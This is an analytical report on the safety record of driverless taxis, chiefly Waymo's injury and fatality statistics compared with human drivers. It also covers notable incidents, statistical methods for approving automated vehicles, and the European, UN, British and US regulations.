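Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. That is more than eight times the distance needed to check a simulated crash rate to within 20%, which is about 32 million miles on real roads. Waymo's record is the largest for driverless cars with public figures for both miles and crashes. Over this distance, injury crashes are frequent enough for their rate to be measured precisely, but deaths are still too rare.

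### Waymo's injury record

US rules require companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles to NHTSA. Waymo compares the number of its crashes in these reports with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
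|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exact. Chance should affect that rate little, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, but the intervals don't account for any error in how Waymo calculated it.

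Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area, which is strong evidence of safety in Los Angeles but weak evidence in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, so a fleet that was no safer would almost certainly have had at least one. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet that was no safer would have a 15% chance of having none. An earlier update, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), put the expected number in Atlanta at 1.2, which raises that chance to 30%.

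### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The method comes from a Waymo paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. It uses police records and mileage data from the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so that the count is comparable with a fleet's.

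Waymo then raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates police never hear about. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

The other adjustment is for location. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so Waymo weights each area by the miles its own cars drive there. The resulting injury benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

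The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, though old cars seem to explain little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than newer ones from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody has the mileage data to make the same comparison with sober drivers in these cities.

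Driverless cars also often travel empty, which lowers the injury count even if they crash just as often. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%, so empty cars cannot explain most of the result.

### An independent count

*Rise of the machines*, a 2026 preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, used a different method. The three researchers collected the federal crash reports for highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property and cases in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. They then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name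 on its side. At least two of the three had to agree, or they discussed the case until they did.

They judged that 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met or might have met this standard. They compared these with human drivers' police-reported crashes, but didn't estimate how many crashes the police had missed.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
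|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers.

The Austin figure, which the trade publication Carrier Management (2026) repeated, contains almost no information because it is based on only two crashes in 0.6 million miles. That count is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo would have been 48% better than human drivers in Austin instead of 4% worse. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

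### What counts as a crash

The overall result depends heavily on the judgement about which crashes a person would have reported. The IIHS sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, most of them very minor. Counting all of them gives about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the police-reported human rate. Counting only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues were sure about gives 0.5, 88% less than the human rate. Their published figure includes those 25 and another 39 doubtful cases.

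For Waymo to be no better than human drivers, 139 of its 308 rejected crashes would have to belong in the count, which is unlikely. Across all companies, 16% of the rejected reports mentioned police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes were counted, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. One can therefore be fairly confident that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, but much less confident about the size of the difference.

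The choice of human drivers to compare against matters as much. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer. The IIHS human crash rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and is about 1.3 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the streets its cars use is about 4.6, even before correcting for unreported crashes. Waymo's choice is probably fairer, since its cars drive mostly in the dense part of the region, but the IIHS rate is easier for outsiders to reproduce and does not depend on a statistical model of where crashes happen.

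NHTSA changed the reporting rules in June 2025, as Waymo (2025) recorded in the release notes for its data. Companies previously had to report any physical contact. They now report damage above a threshold closer to the one for police reports, which should leave researchers much less to read. But totals of reported crashes from before and after the change are not comparable.

### Companies that publish no mileage

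Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies with highly automated vehicles published little or no mileage. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS called for better federal data. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police, nearly all of them in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from this number whether its cars had a higher or lower crash rate than Waymo's.

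Mileage can't show how safe a driverless fleet is without crash data. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) notes that the Chinese service Apollo Go claims over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Tesla reports its U.S. crashes but redacts almost all the important details, including the description of what happened.

The only detailed record, Waymo's, is good. Companies with good records have more reason to publish them, so we can infer little about the rest of the industry from Waymo's results.

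### Two deaths, or six expected

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would result in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Showing a lower rate at 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death, so even a record of 271.3 million miles with no deaths would fall just short. The same record would be enough to show a rate below the 2024 figure of 1.19.

Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles by late August 2026:

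- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A passenger car collided with a Waymo that was standing still, according to the company's federal report, which is reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A Waymo spokesperson blamed a car travelling at extreme speed, as Highways News' *San Francisco* reported. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A Waymo slowed to turn into a car park and let a pedestrian cross. According to the company's report, also on Platform Aeronaut, a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the road, where another car struck and killed them.
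- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

None of these crashes began with a Waymo driving into someone, but leaving them out would be unfair because the human death rate includes deaths no matter who started the crash. The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's figures, so two fatal crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles.

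Comparing two crashes with three expected deaths mixes units. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the human rate should also count vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data contain 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have six over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so this comparison also just misses the 95% standard. Six may be too high, because crashes on slow roads are less often fatal and almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

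Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. It cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Deaths may not have fallen by 95%, as serious crashes have. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal, going by the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks. For Waymo, the share is two in three if both of its fatal crashes are among its three serious ones. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to infer the death rate from the rate of serious injuries.

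### Many releases in one average

More than half of Waymo's recorded miles date from after September 2025. The total was 127 million that month, according to Understanding AI, and more than 220 million at the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo added about 50 million in the next three months. The software changed repeatedly while the miles accumulated.

If the software release responsible for the latest 20 million miles had twice the injury crash rate of its predecessors, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. The published reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, which hardly anyone would notice. Separate figures for that release would make the change obvious, because they would show about 27 injury crashes instead of the expected 13. Even separate figures would not reveal a doubling of serious-injury crashes, because fewer than one would be expected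 at either rate.

Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes the results less certain, that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different products, and that recent miles carry the most weight because there are more of them. In the IIHS data, for example, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the drop could easily be chance. There are now enough injury crashes, however, to divide them at least by half-year. Waymo judges each new release through a separate approval process and does not present the average as evidence for the release.

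Liu and colleagues counted ten US cities with a public Waymo service in early 2026, but the published comparison covers only five areas, none of which gets much snow, and leaves out freeways. An 82% reduction on city streets is therefore not evidence about safety in new cities, in snow or on freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on the Phoenix figures, found no Waymo crashes there related to freeway construction. California has also barred the company's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere.

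### Most crashes happen in ordinary conditions

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half the time while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 24, someone hit the Waymo in some other way. In just one crash, a moving Waymo hit a person or vehicle and its own driving might have been partly to blame.

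Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into the back of a human-driven car, though the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Rear-end crashes still make up a large share of Waymo's crashes because other kinds have fallen much further. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. A few of the 78 reports do suggest that the cars brake too suddenly, including one in which a Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

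Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happen in unremarkable conditions, and Liu and colleagues cited this in favour of testing ordinary driving. The IIHS data fit the finding, since 62 of Waymo's 64 crashes were on dry roads. A developer who tested only for blizzards and wrong-way drivers would miss the situations in which most crashes happen.

Ordinary conditions can account for 90% of crashes without being especially dangerous. Human drivers have 94% of their crashes on dry roads because they do most of their driving there. If 99% of driving took place in ordinary conditions and led to 90% of crashes, the crash rate in the remaining 1% would be 11 times as high. Developers need to know both how many crashes happen in a condition and how dangerous it is. Many crashes in ordinary conditions involve someone driving into a waiting Waymo, and testing the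 Waymo's basic driving skills would not prevent those crashes.

### Failures outside the crash statistics

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

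Waymo reported this crash to NHTSA, but its comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car. The exclusion is reasonable because police records of human drivers' crashes also leave out vehicles that were not touched. However, a Waymo car could stop in a bad place and cause other vehicles to hit each other without worsening the company's published crash rate.

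Many failures involve no crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood still at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, as Thubron reported in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet may drive for months without a power cut and then have dozens of cars fail within minutes, and the rule of three does not hold for failures clustered in this way.

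A targeted test would have been a much better way than more mileage to find the San Francisco problem. Engineers can switch off all the traffic lights in a simulated city and see what a hundred cars do. Testing one car at one junction with its traffic lights off might not reveal the problem, because a single hesitant car causes far less trouble than a group.

### The Cruise dragging

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The driving software had treated moving out of traffic as the safe response to a collision, even though she was trapped underneath. Cruise later settled with NHTSA over its failure to report the crash fully, and its driverless programme did not recover.

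This is a single known case, so it gives no useful failure rate and would barely change an average. Comparisons like Waymo's are based on the worst injury in the whole sequence of events, so if the first impact had already injured the woman seriously, the dragging would not have changed the statistics.

Driving more miles was a very poor way to find this fault. If a person ends up under a car once in 10 million miles, a fleet may have to drive 30 million miles before it encounters the situation, and finding the fault that way harms the person under the car. Engineers could have found it in an afternoon by putting a dummy under a stopped car, if somebody had thought of it. The idea was within reach, because the car was meant to pull over after a collision and collisions with pedestrians are an obvious risk.

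A car can also make the mistake of staying still after a collision. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it. A rule never to move after a collision would have prevented the Cruise dragging, but it would also have kept the Waymo on the teenager's foot. Developers have to test the same software in both situations, because a fix for one may cause the other.

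### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo going around one. The car came from the right-hand side of the bus, crossed in front of it and turned left. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, and further incidents followed, according to The Verge Today.

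Crash reports record a car illegally passing a stopped bus only if the car hits someone. They also omit how many stopped buses the cars met, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate per encounter. If Waymo's cars had illegally passed one bus in five, its injury statistics could have looked the same. Driving on public roads exposed the fault only because people filmed it.

A targeted test needs few runs here. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in five, 14 runs on a test track have a 96% chance of catching the error at least once. Showing that a repair has reduced the failure rate below 1% per encounter takes 299 runs without a failure, which is still feasible. The runs need to vary, because a test in which the car approaches the bus from behind, the most obvious arrangement, would have missed what happened in Atlanta. The incidents after the recall illustrate the risk of checking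 a repair only on the cases that prompted it.

NHTSA looks for patterns like this rather than a high crash rate. It had already opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024, after 17 crashes and five possible traffic violations. These investigations don't contradict Waymo's statistics, because a fleet can be far safer than human drivers on average and still have a defect that needs fixing.

### The child in Santa Monica

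It is harder to say whether the software failed at all in a crash on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from behind a tall SUV. The car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo cited a model in which a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

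That comparison concerns braking, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that the crash happened within two blocks of a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a school zone with a limit of 15 began 40 feet away.

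To find out whether the Waymo drives too fast past a school, engineers have to let it choose its own speed in a street full of parked cars and children, and then decide what speed they would have accepted. The usual track test, in which a dummy steps out in front of a car travelling at a set speed, would not answer this question, though the Waymo would probably do well in it.

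## How test results are combined with other evidence to approve a vehicle

Waymo's record comes from cars already on public roads, but an authority approving a new model has no such record. Strigini (2025) compared this with aviation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Statistics show that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when a new type comes up for certification, it is hard to know whether it will do as well or be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

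Strigini pointed out that developers always take many precautions when they build a car, so assessors always know more about it than the number of miles it has driven. They can combine this knowledge with the test results in a calculation, a written argument, or both.

### Starting from a few beliefs

Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine test results with other evidence. Before the test, the assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior), and Bayes' theorem updates these probabilities with the test results. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a family of priors for which the update is addition. In the simplest case, the prior has the same effect as a number of failure-free miles. If it equals 100 million miles, the car needs another 175 million to reach the RAND minimum of 275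 million.

Nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a car is very safe, but a complete prior must also include, for instance, the probability that the death rate is between two and three per 100 million miles. Such details hardly matter when there is plenty of data, but they can determine the conclusion after a test without failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with other evidence. Before the test, the assessor states only the beliefs that the other evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the vehicle's safety after the test.

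In the main example, a company tries to build a car 100 times safer than US drivers were in 2013, so its target death rate $\varepsilon$ is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. From simulations, checks of the backup systems and experience with similar projects, the assessor is 90% sure that the company has succeeded. The assessor makes no claim about the car's death rate if the company has failed. After the car drives $n$ miles without a death, the assessor works out how sure they can be that its death rate is below the human rate $p$.

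The least favourable prior has only two possible death rates. If the car is good, a clean record is least likely when it only just meets the target, so the method puts the whole 90% on $\varepsilon$. If the car is unacceptable, a clean record is most likely when it is barely worse than human drivers, so the other 10% goes just above $p$. A car with death rate $p$ has a probability of about $e^{-np}$ of driving $n$ miles without a death. With $\theta$ for the initial 90%, the lowest possible confidence after the test is

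$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}+(1-\theta)e^{-np}}.$$

The initial 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The test only has to improve the odds by a factor of 19/9, which takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\varepsilon} \approx 69\text{ million miles}.$$

The same formula gives very different distances for other initial beliefs:

| Initial belief that the car meets its target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
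|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 95% behind RAND's 275 million miles describes the testing procedure, while the 95% behind Zhao and colleagues' 69 million miles is a degree of belief about one particular car. The two distances would be nearly equal for an assessor who starts with even odds.

The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore recommends the method where confidence is already fairly high, because it could then make the amount of testing feasible. Zhao and colleagues suggested basing the initial belief on history, using the share of similar systems that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after similar checks. For driverless cars this history is short. Zhao and colleagues expected much of the confidence to come from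 simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, although such a system can stop for a pedestrian only if something has detected her.

No test, however long, can show that the car is better than its target. The assessor stated no belief about lower death rates, so the method does not take them into account.

### After a death

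If someone dies during the test, the assessor must also state the lowest death rate they believe any car could have. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per $10^{15}$ miles, because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software. With this floor, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The ordinary Poisson calculation requires 435 million.

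The requirement is so high because the least favourable prior has changed. Under the new prior, a death is almost impossible for a good car, so a death is strong evidence that the car being tested is bad. If the assessor could justify a floor of one death per $10^{12}$ miles, about 920 million miles would be enough. The choice between the two floors changes the required mileage by more than 600 million miles, even though nobody will ever observe either floor.

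The effect is larger still after many deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a car involved in 43 deaths would need to have driven 79 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, compared with RAND's figure of 5 billion. At 79 billion miles, the car's observed death rate would be a twentieth of the human rate. They argued that this caution serves public safety, but a regulator could reasonably find it excessive.

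### What earlier miles are worth after a change

Instead of restarting the mileage count with every release, Zhao and colleagues added another belief, the probability $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
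| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% thus adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met its target but has stated only a weaker belief about the new one. An assessor who can justify the same 90% confidence in the new version should start from that and require 69 million miles.

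More driving with the old version hardly reduces the number of miles required. With a doubt of 20%, the requirement never falls below about 160 million miles, and it eventually rises again. It rises because billions of flawless miles may mean that the old version was exceptionally good, and its record would then be no evidence about a successor that might be worse.

The same method works when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a car that has driven in a city in autumn and winter keeps driving there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the first period and 9% of the second, and the assessor is 90% sure that the second is no more dangerous than the first. In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the first period can replace about 120 from the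 second.

The drop from 14% to 9% supports the assessor's belief, but the 90% is still a judgement. Summer may have fewer wet roads but more cyclists, and the car may handle cyclists badly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues left software changes for later work. These are usually harder to assess, because the new version may fail in situations that the old one handled well.

### Letting the fleet grow in stages

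A regulator can also approve a few cars first and allow more as the evidence accumulates. Morton and colleagues treated this as a sequence of decisions in which the manufacturer chooses each quarter how far to drive. It receives a reward if the record becomes good enough for release and a penalty for every dangerous event. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises a scheme by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that uses conservative Bayesian inference. After a safe period, the assessor calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance that a limited future period will also be safe, and the fleet grows accordingly.

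In a simplified version, the assessor is 90% sure that the car has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it gets through each mile safely with an unknown probability $s$. After $n$ safe miles, the chance of another $m$ safe miles is

$$\frac{0.9+0.1\,s^{\,n+m}}{0.9+0.1\,s^{\,n}}.$$

The assessor uses the worst-case chance that the cars will drive a further period without failure. If that period is as long as the failure-free driving so far, the chance is 97%. Littlewood and Strigini gave only even odds in this situation, but their observer had no other evidence. If the further period is three times as long, the chance is still 95%. A regulator who wants at least 95% at each stage after the first could therefore approve 1 million miles, then 3 million, 12 million, 48 million and 192 million, for a total of 256 million if no failures occur. The first stage relies on the initial 90% confidence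 alone.

A serious fault in the car will probably show up while the fleet is small and can harm few people. This approach works less well for faults that depend on conditions the early stages did not include, such as snow, because the calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the previous ones. The people on the road in the early stages also bear more of the risk. Strigini mentioned another RAND report that favoured rapid adoption so that roads would become safer sooner, and noted that such a policy raises an ethical question about transferring risk between present and future users.

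### Why a failure log needs detail

All these calculations use failure records, which may be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor, a program that checks the driving software's plans and either allows them or intervenes. A coarse log records that the monitor failed, but not whether it intervened unnecessarily (a false alarm) or allowed something dangerous (a miss).

The missing detail makes no difference until there is a failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's cases, the monitor's target is 1.09 failures per 10 billion decisions, and the assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor meets it. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which justify 95% confidence in a limit just above the target. Its next decision is wrong. An assessor using the coarse log would conclude that roughly 10 billion further correct decisions are enough to restore the 95% confidence.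 If the log records the type of failure, about 10 trillion are needed. With 1,000 cars each making ten decisions a second, 10 billion decisions would take about 12 days and 10 trillion about 32 years.

Better information increases the requirement because the type of failure can be evidence against the monitor. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. A monitor that meets its target might do so by making almost no false alarms, only misses. The assessor has not ruled this out, and if it is true, the false alarm is strong evidence that this monitor does not meet its target. A log that records only that a failure occurred hides this evidence, because a monitor at its target is almost as likely to produce some failure as one just above the limit.

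The assessor with the coarse log used a method meant to be cautious but still reached an over-optimistic result, because the method gives the most cautious answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor puts into it. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have occurred and using the lowest result.

The numbers are illustrative, and the factor of a thousand depends on an assumed floor of one in $10^{15}$ decisions for each type of failure. Without such a floor, a single failure of known type reduces the confidence to zero, and further testing cannot restore it. The example is therefore better evidence for keeping detailed logs than for requiring 10 trillion decisions.

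When the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, even a detailed log may not show whether the braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the result depends on their model of the other road users. Decisions made in quick succession are also not independent. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence first rises with the number of correct decisions and later falls, because a very long record without errors may only mean that the car has been in easy conditions.

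### What the standards ask for

Such a calculation can support one claim in a safety case. Four industry standards describe the work that supports most of the other claims. System B, the detector that misses every pedestrian in heavy rain at night, helps show how the standards differ.

| Standard | What it covers | What it mainly asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic parts that malfunction, such as a camera that stops sending images | A process |
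| ISO 21448 | Functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as System B in the rain | An argument, with tests and monitoring to support it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components, including how engineers justify claims about them | An argument |
| UL 4600 | The evidence behind safety claims for autonomous products | An argument that others can examine |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it would be, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be and how independent the checks must be. The standard also requires documents and test results for individual pieces of software. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to Salako and Muhammad's summary, none of these standards sets a maximum crash rate for the whole car.

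ISO 26262 allows manufacturers to cite earlier operation in a "proven in use" argument. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, such rules do not specify how much weight the earlier evidence should have after a change, so assessors often accept all of it or none.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven cars and the state of the art. It gives a number only in a footnote, which suggests that $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered". Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it creates no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses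 in comparable services and situations.

At 25 miles per hour, $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour is 0.4 per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate. Demonstrating $10^{-7}$ takes 30 million hours of driving without a death, by the rule of three. The EU has so far limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year, and 1,500 cars driving 12 hours a day would take about four and a half years to accumulate those hours. A manufacturer therefore cannot demonstrate this rate on the road before approval and has to argue for it from other evidence.

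The regulation is much more definite about particular situations. The car must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. At up to 60 km/h, it must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. For cut-ins, the required response follows from a short calculation. If the other vehicle is 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) slower, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force, it needs

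$$\frac{13.9}{2\times 6}+0.1+\frac{0.3}{2} \approx 1.41\text{ seconds}.$$

The car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in at least 1.41 seconds before the two would collide, if that vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The regulation applies this requirement in all weather, although no car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice. Manufacturers may use other parameters if they document their reasons and support them with data from cars in service.

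When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h, so it would have fallen just short of this requirement. However, it hit the child at only 10 km/h, and a car that slowed from 50 to 30 km/h would meet the requirement but do far more harm.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking and left the indicative death rate unchanged. It was meant to prepare for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations, starting with parking systems. These systems may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path. Under the braking assumptions above, a car can stop within one metre only if it is driving at about 8 km/h or slower. Such a strict requirement is conceivable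 in a car park because cars can drive that slowly there.

### The United Nations, Britain and the United States

The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for driverless systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, lists what manufacturers need: a safety case, an audited safety management system, extensive validation and continued monitoring. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

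Sidley noted that the draft contained no single performance figure. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulations, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. The rules also exclude systems that modify themselves by learning while they drive. No statistical test of a fixed release could cover such systems.

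UN News expected the new regulation to take effect about a month after its adoption. In Canada, the rules become enforceable only once the government writes them into domestic regulation, according to Bennett Jones. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the texts but, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

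Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark, the "careful and competent" human driver. This is stricter than the average for all drivers, which includes drunk and distracted ones. Leaving out US crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver lowers the 2024 death rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 per 100 million miles, which raises the minimum distance that must be driven without a death from 252 million to about 360 million miles. The death rate for careful and competent drivers is unknown because nobody has counted the miles they drive.

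The standard can also be applied to a single crash, by asking whether a careful driver would have avoided it. This is easier to test, but the answer depends on the model of the driver, as it did in the simulations by Xiao and colleagues. A car could match a careful driver in every test scenario and still have a higher crash rate if it gets into difficult situations more often.

The United States supported the UN rules, according to UN News, but it lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so no federal authority examines a safety case before a new model goes on sale. NHTSA acts mostly afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add their own restrictions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

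### How a developer decides on a release

In the American system, the developer makes the most important decision. Waymo approves each release separately, and even if it waited for a release to accumulate its own miles, those miles could show little about deaths. At the fleet's recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, a month without a death would show only that the release's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, a limit about 16 times the human rate.

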